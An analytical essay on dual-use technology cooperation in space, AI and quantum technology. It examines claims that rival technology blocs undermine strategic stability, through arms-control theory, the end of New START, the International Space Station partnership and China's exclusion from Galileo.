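# Dual-use technology cooperation, rival blocs and strategic stability in space, AI and quantum technology

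## How dual-use cooperation could divide states and unsettle deterrence

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, the same satellite navigation signal can guide a taxi to an address and a missile to a target. States often develop such technology together because space stations, satellite networks and advanced laboratories are expensive and few countries have all the specialists they need. These joint projects can tie rivals to each other, or they can exclude a rival and give it a reason to build its own system.

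The effect of dual-use cooperation depends largely on who takes part. Cooperation between rivals, such as the United States and Russia or China, gives each side some knowledge of how the other works and something to lose if relations break down. Cooperation within a camp, such as between China and Russia or between the United States and its allies, can have the opposite effect, because partners who supply one another well need the rival less. A single project can have both effects if it includes two adversaries but excludes a third.

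Fragmentation occurs when states, firms and researchers split into groups whose technology, rules or markets exclude one another. The same thing happens on a small scale when friends use two messaging apps that cannot exchange messages, and every newcomer must pick one or put up with both. Among states, the extreme result is a technology bloc, a group that relies on one set of suppliers, standards and rules and shuts out another group's. Governments do much of the shutting out through export controls, which forbid the transfer of listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or require a licence for it.

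Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for more and newer weapons in peacetime (arms-race stability). Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can reach a similar stability over prices, because each owner knows that the other would quickly match a cut.

Crisis stability and arms-race stability both depend heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A government that is sure of this ability can wait when a warning comes in, while one that doubts it has a reason to fire early or build more weapons. The doubt may concern the weapons themselves or nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Improving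 crisis stability can also weaken arms-race stability. For example, a state that sends more missile submarines to sea makes a first strike against it more futile, but may also start an arms race.

### From exclusion to an arms race

Daniel Balazs (2025), in *China-Russia Dual-Use Technology Cooperation*, a short commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, connects these ideas. The subject is Chinese–Russian work on the Moon, AI and quantum technology, and the argument comes apart into four claims:

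1. Projects that exclude a rival prompt the rival to create an alternative.
2. Other states sort themselves between the original and the alternative.
3. The resulting groups develop technology with military potential.
4. Their competition raises the risk of an arms race, and strategic stability falls.

Balazs's evidence that exclusion pushes countries and companies towards new partners is solid for AI but weaker for space and quantum technology. After the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company looked for new partners in Russia, and in 2020 it set up a joint AI laboratory with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. The Moon looks like a similar case, since US rules keep China out of the American Artemis programme and Russia found that programme too centred on the United States. But Balazs dates both Artemis and the Chinese plan for a lunar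 station to 2017, so the two may have developed side by side. For quantum technology, Balazs lists a Chinese–Russian test of encrypted communication over 3,800 kilometres in December 2023, American partnerships with countries such as Japan, India and Israel, and US restrictions on quantum investment in and exports to China. Nothing in this list shows that exclusion from one partnership led to another.

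Balazs cites membership counts as evidence that states are sorting into blocs over the Moon: the US-led Artemis Accords have at least 56 signatories, the Chinese-led lunar station project has at least 12 members, and two countries, Senegal and Thailand, belong to both. The evidence for AI is weaker, and Balazs acknowledges that the split there is "less obvious". Almost 60 states support an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, while China put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and proposed a new global AI organisation in July 2025.

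Early in the commentary, Balazs writes that most states join one lunar group and not the other. Later, in arguing that a US–China thaw or de-escalation in Ukraine could still reverse the trend, Balazs writes that most international groupings overlap rather than exclude one another. Both statements may be accurate, but the second is hard to reconcile with any talk of blocs. A country that has joined one programme may not have joined the other yet, or may see no use in it.

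The military claim is based on what the technologies could do, and Balazs acknowledges that none of the joint projects has a declared military purpose. Quantum encryption would let forces coordinate without an enemy listening in. Chinese and Russian officials also discussed military AI in February 2024, though few details are public. These are fair grounds for concern, but they do not show that the groups are building military systems together.

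Balazs then devotes one sentence of argument to strategic stability, without citing a source or defining the term. Since Balazs speaks of an arms race, the worry is presumably arms-race stability, but Balazs doesn't explain whose retaliatory forces the new technologies would endanger, or how. Balazs writes in the opening summary that division "could" harm stability, but drops the "could" by the end without offering further evidence.

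### Suspicion and inspection

International relations theory offers a mechanism that Balazs could have used: the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, gives an example of how dual-use technology makes this worse. A harmless net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. Suppose one country launches such a net. Its rival can see the net but can't tell what it is for. If the rival wrongly assumes good faith, it may lose its satellites in a war, which is worse than wasting some money on a weapon it didn't need. So it builds the weapon, and the first country, which only wanted to clear debris, responds to what is now a real threat, starting an arms race that neither government wanted.

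Separation into blocs could plausibly make this worse, because engineers who work on a machine together know what it is for. This argument supports the last claim in the chain better than any Balazs gives, but it would also need evidence.

Rivals can interrupt the spiral by agreeing on limits. Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and every modern arms control agreement limits something with a civilian use, so dual use alone does not determine whether rivals can agree to limit a technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether they can depends on two properties of the technology.

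Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe adapt the idea from older work, including Robert Jervis's from 1978, which holds that cooperation is more likely when states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Size and shape matter, as does how a state makes and deploys the technology. In the 1970s the Americans and the Soviets used much the same rocket technology for space launches and nuclear missiles, but a launch centre with liquid-fuelled rockets above ground looked very different from a field of buried missile silos.

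Integration is how widely a technology is used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Long-range rockets have two main uses, launching spacecraft and delivering warheads, while ships have many.

A state needs more inspection to catch a cheat when distinguishability is low. High integration reduces how much inspection the host can tolerate, because inspectors see more that is outside the agreement. For example, a team that visits a shipyard to check on battleships also learns about the other vessels there. A deal is possible only if the host can tolerate enough inspection to detect cheating. When low distinguishability and high integration occur together, there may be no acceptable level of inspection, and Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

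| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few technical obstacles: long-range ballistic missiles | Inspection exposes too much, but states can often do without intrusive visits: aircraft, warships |
| **Low distinguishability** | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can accept intensive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, space capabilities |

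Vaynman and Volpe checked the theory against 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in the modern era. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone. The main example Vaynman and Volpe give is the superpowers' failed Cold War attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons. The theory's good fit deserves a little caution because the ratings are qualitative and were made by the same people who devised the theory. Vaynman and Volpe also note that technology has these effects other things being equal, and that politics can still prevent an agreement that the technology would permit.

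Satellites, like space capabilities generally, are classed in the dead zone. Other states can track a satellite's orbit but often learn little from it about the satellite's purpose, and both armies and ordinary businesses depend on satellites for communication and positioning.

An AI model probably fits the same category even more clearly. A trained model is a file of numbers, and the same file might be used to sort hospital scans or drone video, with no outward sign of which. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), AI-assisted targeting is now routine in armed conflicts. An inspector looking for forbidden uses would have to see the data and the surrounding systems, which armies and companies would be very reluctant to show a foreigner.

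Quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms or other very small systems to measure time, gravity or magnetic fields very precisely, are harder to classify. Their distinguishability is low, since a geologist could use one to look for ore and a navy could use one to navigate without satellite signals. Their integration is also low for now, because few industries or armed forces rely on them. That puts them nearer to nuclear technology than to satellites, in the category where states dislike intrusive inspection but can tolerate it. If the sensors succeed and spread, their integration will rise and they will move into the dead zone.

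The best time to limit a technology of this kind is therefore early, before everyone depends on it. But governments may be least willing then, because they do not yet know what they would be giving up. Vaynman and Volpe respond that states can write flexible terms into an agreement and revise them later. That helps somewhat, although a government that expects a breakthrough may still prefer to wait for it.

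### The end of New START

Long-range missiles sit in the most favourable cell of the table, and Washington and Moscow limited them by treaty for decades. The last of these treaties was New START, signed in 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (roughly, those on weapons that can reach the other's homeland), 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, each of which holds a single warhead. The hosts could cover the vehicles to hide their design as long as inspectors could still count them, which addressed the conflict between detection and disclosure.

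Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the inspections and data exchanges ended, but the inspection method did not cause the treaty's end. The treaty permitted only one extension, of five years, which the parties had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that no legally binding limit has since applied to the number of strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia may deploy. *End of New START* (Sokov, 2026) points out that when the two countries were previously without such a treaty, negotiations were under way and a successor was in sight.

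Much of the wider arms control system had already gone. RUSI's *New START Expiry* lists the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and the Russian withdrawal from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023. The United States never ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Some older multilateral obligations survive, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty's duty to pursue disarmament and the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but they do not limit the size of the American or Russian arsenal.

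The numerical limits now survive only as a conditional promise. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. On 11 February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did not exceed them. Later that month an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to that effect, according to the news site Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. Because the inspections have ended, each side must rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other is keeping to the limits.

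SIPRI estimated in January 2026 that the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia 1,796. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they do not show a breach. SIPRI includes warheads stored at bases with operational forces, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry.

Some confidence-building measures also survive. These are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that reduce the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. In January 2026 Sokov judged that the Cold War measures still worked, but that only the communication link between Washington and Moscow met present needs. *After the New START treaty*, a Deep Cuts fact sheet written before the treaty expired, mentions agreements to announce ballistic missile launches, one between the United States and Russia and another between Russia and China. Hours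 after the treaty expired, the Pentagon said that it and Moscow would restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026).

A replacement treaty is not close. Washington wants one that covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, and China declines to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to the declaration in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). A Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), noted that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the meeting might become a starting point but that there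 were no grounds to expect formal talks, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

The lapse of New START shows why technology should not be overemphasized as an obstacle to arms control. Politics ended limits on the weapons that are easiest to inspect, and limits on satellites or AI models face the same political obstacles as well as technical ones.

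### What separation might prevent

Dependence on an adversary carries dangers too, although Balazs treats the separation of technologies as the danger. A state that buys an irreplaceable part from a rival gives that rival leverage to use in a crisis. SIPRI describes this happening in the arms industry. China has steadily tightened its restrictions on exports of critical materials since 2020, and several of the world's largest arms companies have named such restrictions as a major risk to their operations. To protect themselves, states and companies have looked for other suppliers, often among political or economic allies, which is also a form of fragmentation.

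Separating supply chains protects states from being cut off, but it is expensive. Smaller markets lose economies of scale, so SIPRI expects weapons prices to rise and military budgets to buy less. It is hard to say in general whether separation also makes conflict less likely. A state with its own source of supply is less vulnerable to threats, but it also has less reason to avoid a rupture. Whether the dependence is mutual or one-sided probably matters most. If two rivals need each other about equally, separation removes a restraint on both, but if only one needs the other, it mostly removes a means of blackmail.

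A more basic objection is that divided markets may have little effect on deterrence. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* calls the American nuclear force "largely invulnerable" and more than sufficient to deter any adversary. Sokov describes the strategic balance as "highly resilient" and expects new weapons programmes to have no tangible effect on it for several years. The European Policy Centre's *The end of New START should be the start of Europe's nuclear reckoning* (2026) also warns against overstating the immediate military consequences of the treaty's end, since both countries can maintain parity without a treaty. If these assessments are right, a first strike would remain as suicidal as before even if the world split into two chip markets and two Moon programmes.

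This argument is strong for the United States and Russia in the near term, but weaker for states with smaller forces. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, of which only 34 were deployed in January 2026. A survivable arsenal also does not prevent mistakes. Sokov thinks the balance is resilient, but he also thinks the risk of escalation may be as high as in the worst days of the Cold War, because a government can misread a rival's actions even when neither would gain from attacking.

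Dual-use technology can also affect whether nuclear forces survive an attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with more than 100 drones smuggled into the country over several months. According to reports cited by SIPRI, the attack damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia had to disperse its bomber force. Drones, a dead-zone technology, had reached part of a nuclear arsenal. Russia kept its missiles and submarines, so it could still retaliate.

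The attack supports half of Balazs's argument. It shows that dual-use technology can endanger nuclear forces, but a country at war carried it out with small drones, and the existence of rival technology blocs does not explain it. To support the last claim in the argument, one would have to show that a particular technology threatens a state's retaliatory forces or its command of them, and that the division into blocs brought the threat on sooner or made it harder to limit.

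### Questions for each case

Any joint project in space, AI or quantum technology can be put to the test with five questions:

- Whom did the project exclude, and was it by law, by refusal or by the excluded state's own choice?
- Did a second system follow, and would the excluded state have built it anyway?
- Must other states choose between the two, or can they join both, as Senegal and Thailand have on the Moon?
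- What is the military use, and have armed forces adopted it or is it only a possibility?
- Did stability change, either in a state's confidence that it could retaliate or in its incentive to build more weapons?

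## US–Russian cooperation on the International Space Station

The International Space Station is a laboratory about the size of a football field, roughly 400 kilometres above the Earth, and crews have lived on it continuously since November 2000. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), an audit by NASA's inspector general, describes the station's two connected segments. Roscosmos, the Russian state space corporation, runs one, and NASA runs the other with the Canadian, European and Japanese agencies. The partnership has outlasted New START and continued through Russia's war in Ukraine, so it is a good case for testing whether joint projects make rivals less dangerous to each other.

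### From Apollo–Soyuz to a shared station

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to dock an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz. The same summit produced the first treaties limiting strategic weapons. The two craft met in orbit on 17 July 1975, and their commanders shook hands through the open hatch.

Soyuz carried ordinary air at sea-level pressure, while Apollo carried pure oxygen at about a third of that pressure. Anyone who moved straight from Soyuz into Apollo risked decompression sickness, so the Americans built an airlock to go between the craft, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to shorten the wait in the airlock. Earlier docking gear had paired a probe on one craft with a socket on the other, but the new mechanism had the same design on both sides. Each country built its own half to agreed measurements without having to reveal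 much about the rest of its spacecraft.

Apollo–Soyuz made the two countries' hardware compatible, but neither country needed the other once the mission was over. The Soviet Union resumed its anti-satellite tests in February 1976, seven months after the flight. In 1982 the United States let the space cooperation agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland.

Russia joined the station programme in 1993 for more practical reasons. NASA's planned station, Freedom, was over budget, and in June it survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. Russia had years of experience with space stations and very little money. In September Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, announced a plan to combine their stations, and in December the existing partners formally invited Russia to join. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals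 Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists several reasons why rivals work together on strategic technology, and uses the station as an example of pooling money and expertise. Its example of cooperation that reduces uncertainty between armed forces is the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over other members' territory.

Washington also feared that states seeking missiles, such as Iran, would hire Russian rocket engineers, many of whom had little or no pay after the Soviet collapse, and it wanted to prevent this. Another aim was to stop a deal in which Russia would supply India with cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, and the knowledge to make them. Under American pressure, Russia withheld the knowledge and promised to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. NASA, for its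 part, agreed to pay Russia $400 million, largely for flights to the Russian station Mir.

The results were mixed. India received finished engines and then spent about two decades developing its own, a fairly clear case of exclusion leading to a substitute. The US government said Russian institutes still helped Iran's missile programme during the 1990s, and it imposed sanctions on several of them. In 2000 Congress barred most station payments to Russia unless the president could certify that such help had stopped. In 2005 it made an exception because NASA needed seats on Soyuz. Nobody knows how many engineers would have gone abroad without the station, but by then NASA's dependence on Russia was interfering with the non-proliferation policy that had helped to bring Russia into the project.

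### What each side supplies

Drag from the thin air at 400 kilometres lowers the station by a kilometre or two in a typical month. Most of the boosts that raise it again come from the engines of Russia's Zvezda module and Progress cargo ships. Progress ships also refill the station's propellant tanks.

The station relies on both its American and Russian segments to control its orientation. The American segment has four heavy spinning wheels, called control moment gyroscopes, which turn the station without using fuel. But the wheels can absorb only a limited amount of momentum. When they reach that limit, thrusters, usually on the Russian segment, have to hold the station steady while the wheels reset.

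The large American solar arrays generate most of the station's power, and the Russian segment draws on them. The control centres in Houston and near Moscow also depend on each other. When debris comes too close, the US military's tracking network usually provides the warning, the two centres agree on a manoeuvre, and the Russian centre commands the engines.

NASA could have avoided some of its dependence on Russian propulsion. Russia's Zvezda module ran about two years late because Russia was short of money, and NASA began work on two American replacements for Russian propulsion. According to a status report on SpaceRef, NASA stopped developing the first in October 2000, once Zvezda was in orbit, and cancelled the second in March 2001 because of its budget and the lower risk of losing Russian propulsion. American cargo ships have since helped raise the station's orbit, including a Cygnus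 in 2022 and a Dragon in 2024, but NASA still relies on Russian thrusters and fuel.

Neither side can abandon the station, because it weighs more than 400 tonnes and its descent must be controlled. NASA has hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will steer it into an empty part of the Pacific. *NASA IG Worries About Lack of Redundancy for ISS Operations* reports that Russia must still stay until the end, since its engines are needed to keep the station at the right altitude until then. NASA's inspector general also doubted that SpaceX could finish the vehicle in the planned five and a half years, because comparable spacecraft have taken about eight and a half.

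### Nine years of buying seats

Crew transport was much more one-sided. After NASA retired the space shuttle in July 2011, Soyuz was the only way to reach the station or leave it. TASS, quoting the 2019 audit, reports that NASA had bought 70 seats on flights from 2006 to 2020 for $3.9 billion. Seats cost $55.4 million on average, but prices ranged from about $21.3 million to $86 million. The lack of a competitor after 2011 presumably explains part of the difference.

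After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the Americans send their astronauts up by trampoline. Russia nevertheless continued to sell NASA seats on its Soyuz spacecraft.

SpaceX's Crew Dragon ended the reliance on Soyuz in 2020, when NASA certified it to carry astronauts. GeekWire's *NASA watchdog report sharpens SpaceX vs Boeing spaceship cost debate* gives the inspector general's estimate of $55 million for a Dragon seat, compared with about $84 million on Soyuz and $90 million on Boeing's Starliner. NASA OIG notes that Starliner still lacks certification. Problems on its first crewed flight, in June 2024, turned a mission of about 10 days into a stay of nearly 10 months for its two astronauts. The United States therefore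 has only one working crew vehicle for the station, and Soyuz is still a valuable backup.

### Why the station survived 2022 and ExoMars did not

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Biden said that sanctions would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, then the head of Roscosmos, publicly asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe. Russia stopped selling rocket engines to American companies and recalled its launch teams from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana. In July, Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told Vladimir Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024. Russia did not leave, and in 2023 it committed to taking part until 2028.

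Also in July 2022, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats without payment. An American flies on a Soyuz and a Russian on a Crew Dragon, so that if one type of craft cannot fly or has to leave early, people trained on both segments remain aboard. Having two vehicles proved useful that December, when a docked Soyuz lost its coolant, leaving two Russians and an American without a safe ride home. Russia sent up an empty replacement, and until it arrived NASA kept a place for the American in a docked Dragon.

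By contrast, the European Space Agency (ESA) suspended its cooperation with Russia on the Mars rover Rosalind Franklin in March 2022 and ended it on 12 July. ESA had built the rover for its ExoMars programme, and Russia was to provide the rocket, much of the landing craft and the rover's small radioactive heaters. The launch had been due that September. Rogozin responded by ordering the cosmonauts to stop working with a European robotic arm on the station. Nine days after ESA's decision, however, the Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti and the Russian cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev went on a spacewalk together to work on the arm.

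ESA probably left the rover project with Russia but stayed in the space station partnership because the station was harder to leave. Europe's anger at Moscow cannot by itself explain why ESA treated the two projects differently. The station was in orbit with people aboard, and each side supplied something the other could not quickly replace. The rover was on the ground, and ESA could replace the Russian parts if it accepted a long delay and a large bill. European governments agreed to pay for a new lander in November 2022, and in 2024 NASA agreed to provide a rocket, braking engines and heaters for a launch planned for 2028.

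The rover also required politicians to accept new cooperation with Russia, while the station only required them to let existing work continue. To launch the rover, ESA would have had to ship it to Baikonur, the Russian-run spaceport in Kazakhstan, and work with Russian industry on a new venture during a war. An orbiter that ESA and Russia had sent to Mars in 2016 supports this explanation, since it kept operating with Russian instruments aboard after the rover partnership ended.

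### The station's future after 2030

Engineering problems have recently caused more trouble than politics. Russia's Zvezda module has leaked air for years. According to SpaceNews, NASA's inspector general warned in 2021 that the cracks might affect the station's "long-term structural health". On 5 June 2026, the leak doubled to about 900 grams of air a day while the Russians were trying to repair it. NASA ordered five people, including one Russian, into a Crew Dragon to prepare for evacuation, and they left the capsule about two hours later. Roscosmos said there was no immediate threat. According to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026), the two agencies had argued for months over what caused the leaks and how to fix them.

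Five weeks later they extended the partnership. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, announced the agreement on 14 July. He had previously given 2028 as the end date. The agreement settled NASA OIG's (2024) concern that Russia had not committed to 2030 or to the plan for bringing the station down. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was at Baikonur that day for the launch of an American and two Russians on a Soyuz. He said the talks had also touched on common technical standards for the two countries' future stations.

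The seat exchanges are also continuing. Russian cosmonaut Sergey Teteryatnikov joined NASA's Crew-13 mission, according to *Russian Cosmonaut Highlights Strong Russia-US Cooperation in Space Exploration* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In late October Roscosmos announced that the exchanges would run until 2030, and in November NASA confirmed that they would continue. *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*, a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, adds that NASA sees no technical obstacle to operating the ISS after 2030 and that Bakanov has spoken of sinking it in 2031 or 2032.

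The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in June 2026 that the official plan is still to bring the station down by the end of 2030 and move to commercial stations. NASA expects to decide in 2027 whether to keep to that date; if it does, the station will begin to descend in 2028, partly through manoeuvres by the Russian segment, and SpaceX's vehicle will follow in mid-2029 (New Space Economy, *Can NASA Replace the International Space Station With Commercial Space Stations*, 2026). NASA asked companies for commercial station proposals in October (Houston Public Media, *NASA is decommissioning the ISS*, 2026). Senators had wanted to keep the present station until September 2032, but the compromise bill that congressional committees released on 8 December requires only a continuous human presence in low orbit until then (Smith, *House and Senate Committees Release New NASA Authorization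 Bill*, 2026).

It is much less clear what would replace the partnership. Bakanov said in August that space cooperation with the United States was possible after the station closes, according to ABC Color's *Rusia considera posible cooperación espacial con EE.UU. tras cierre de la EEI* (2026). Common standards would be useful because a spacecraft that fits the other side's docking port can rescue its crew. But an arrangement based on them would be closer to Apollo–Soyuz, in which the hardware was compatible and either government could leave easily.

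### Trust between engineers and between governments

Supporters of joint science often say it builds trust between countries, and it plainly builds some among the people who do the work. Five weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei returned on a Soyuz with two cosmonauts, and Russian recovery teams met them in Kazakhstan. The argument over the leaks shows that even this trust has limits. It is mostly confidence that the other side's engineers are competent and will follow the agreed procedure, and it is little guide to what their governments intend.

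Evidence of political trust is harder to find. Both major joint projects began when relations were already improving, Apollo–Soyuz during détente and the station after the Cold War, so good relations at the start are little evidence that cooperation creates trust. Periods of poor relations are a better test, and the station did not prevent the annexation of Crimea or the invasion of Ukraine. ABC News' *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for U.S.-Russian crew launch* (2026) reports that Isaacman's trip to Baikonur was the first by a NASA chief in eight years, that plans for a possible Russian role in the American Moon programme collapsed, and that Roscosmos turned to China. If work on the station were creating political trust, it would probably have led to more joint projects by now.

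There is also little sign that the station restrained either side's military space programme. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and created its Space Force in 2019, both while Americans and Russians were living together on the station. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the station's crew, including Russians, had to shelter from the debris. The danger to its own cosmonauts did not stop Russia from carrying out the test, which suggests that the partnership was a weak restraint at most.

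American and Russian engineers know what the station is for because they built it together. The previous section suggested that such knowledge could ease the security dilemma, but it does not extend to the satellites and missiles that their governments build elsewhere. Roscosmos includes the design bureau that designed Sarmat, an intercontinental nuclear missile. NASA can work with such an organisation because the station agreement covers a civil project with defined connections between the segments, and because American export controls limit what NASA's engineers may share. The separation between civil and military work is not perfect, since the Pentagon has run experiments on the station, but neither government has made the partnership depend on the other's weapons programmes.

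That separation probably helped the station to last, but it cannot be the whole reason, because ExoMars was at least as remote from weapons and collapsed within months. The difference was mutual dependence, which gave both governments a reason to protect the station but no reason to restrain themselves elsewhere. Relations might have been even worse without joint science. That cannot be tested directly, and the station's survival is not enough to show it.

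### China's separate station

The partnership that linked the United States and Russia left out China. Chinese officials said in 2007 that they hoped to take part, but the United States did not invite them, and since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. China finished assembling its own station, Tiangong, in 2022.

China approved a crewed programme with a space station as its final stage in September 1992, more than a year before Russia was invited to join the American-led station. China's plan for a station therefore did not result from its exclusion, although exclusion may have made Tiangong more urgent and removed any temptation to drop it. Other countries could in principle use both stations, but few can afford to. In January 2023 ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said that the agency had neither the budget nor the political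 approval to take part in a second one.

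## China's exclusion from Galileo and the growth of BeiDou

China never joined the International Space Station, but it did join Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, and later lost its place. China had started its own system, BeiDou, before it joined Galileo, and completed it as a global system in 2020. Its exclusion from Galileo therefore does not explain why it started a rival system.

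### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. But a phone's clock is cheap, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown. For each satellite,

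measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

The true distance from each satellite depends on the receiver's three coordinates, so four satellites give four equations with four unknowns. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, describes both Galileo and BeiDou as working this way.

The operator of an open signal publishes the signal's code so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. An enemy can also use the signal, or broadcast a fake that makes receivers calculate the wrong position. An encrypted signal uses a secret code, so only authorised receivers can use it and it is much harder to fake.

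Encryption doesn't stop jamming, which drowns a signal in noise on the same frequency. But if an army's encrypted signal has its own frequency, the army can jam the other navigation signals over a battlefield and still navigate. GPS, the American system, has an encrypted signal called the M-code for this purpose. Galileo's is the Public Regulated Service, which European governments reserve for police, emergency services and security forces, and BeiDou's is the "authorised service".

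### From partner to outsider

Europe built Galileo largely to avoid depending on the United States. European forces had relied entirely on GPS in the Kosovo War (Matias, 2007, *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*). Chinese participation promised money and access to a huge market. Washington objected to sharing dual-use technology with Beijing and feared that Chinese forces might use Galileo in a war over Taiwan.

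The EU and China concluded the *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* in October 2003 (Council of the European Union, 2003). It covered research, manufacturing, standards and radio frequencies, and committed China to contribute financially. China would need a separate agreement to access Galileo's secure signal, the system's security features or classified information. The preamble recognised "the advanced state of China's satellite navigation activities, notably the Beidou programme".

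In October 2004 a Chinese state agency, the National Remote Sensing Center, joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which ran the project's development phase. *China and Europe* (2005), a statement by the Undertaking reprinted in Times Higher Education, put China's pledge at €200 million. Of this, €70 million was for Chinese participation in the development phase and €130 million was for deployment, to be invested through the private consortium that would run Galileo. By the time of the statement, three Chinese experts had moved into the Undertaking's Brussels office.

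The pledge gave China less influence than the amount suggests. SpaceNews reported in June 2006 that China would spend almost all the money at home, on ground installations and on its own navigation industry. China's cash deposit for a share in the Undertaking was €5 million.

China's share was about to lapse. The Undertaking was due to close at the end of 2006, and its successor, which would own Galileo and manage the secure signal, was not open to governments outside Europe. Israel, which had also deposited €5 million, lost its share in the same way, so the rule did not single out China.

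China's exclusion also had a financial cause. According to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*, security concerns and the collapse of the public-private financing plan had pushed China out of major decisions by 2007. Most of China's money was to have come through a private consortium, and without one that route disappeared. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," Gongling Sun, the European representative of a Chinese state space company, said later.

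Some cooperation survived years of argument about frequencies. In 2012 the two sides agreed to keep their joint training centre for satellite navigation open.

### Two secure signals in the same place

By mid-2006 China was telling European governments that it might build a global system, then called Compass, and put its secure signal on the same frequencies as Galileo's. The two signals would not interfere with each other in normal use, because each receiver picks out its own system's code and ignores the other. Jamming those frequencies, however, would block both.

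A 2008 SpaceNews editorial gave the example of a threat to a dam or a nuclear plant. European officials might want to block BeiDou in the area, but that would also cut off the secure Galileo signal their own emergency teams needed. China would face the same problem if it wanted to jam Galileo. Overlapping signals therefore give some protection to a country that fears jamming.

European officials knew this because France had earlier proposed doing the same to the United States, by placing Galileo's secure signal on top of the M-code so that the Americans could not jam one without losing the other. According to a 2012 SpaceNews article, the State and Defense departments threatened to end all cooperation on satellite navigation, and Europe moved its signal. Europe thereby implicitly accepted that the American military could jam Galileo while still using GPS.

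The settlement was the *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011), which the parties signed in June 2004. It requires the two systems to be compatible but exempts "areas of military operations", which leaves room for local jamming. An annex fixes the shape of each signal, and classified documents set out the tests they must pass. A party that wants to change its signals must notify the other, which then has three months to raise security concerns. Although military and civilian uses of satellites are generally hard to tell apart, compliance with an agreement like this is fairly easy to check because anyone with a good antenna can detect which frequencies a satellite uses.

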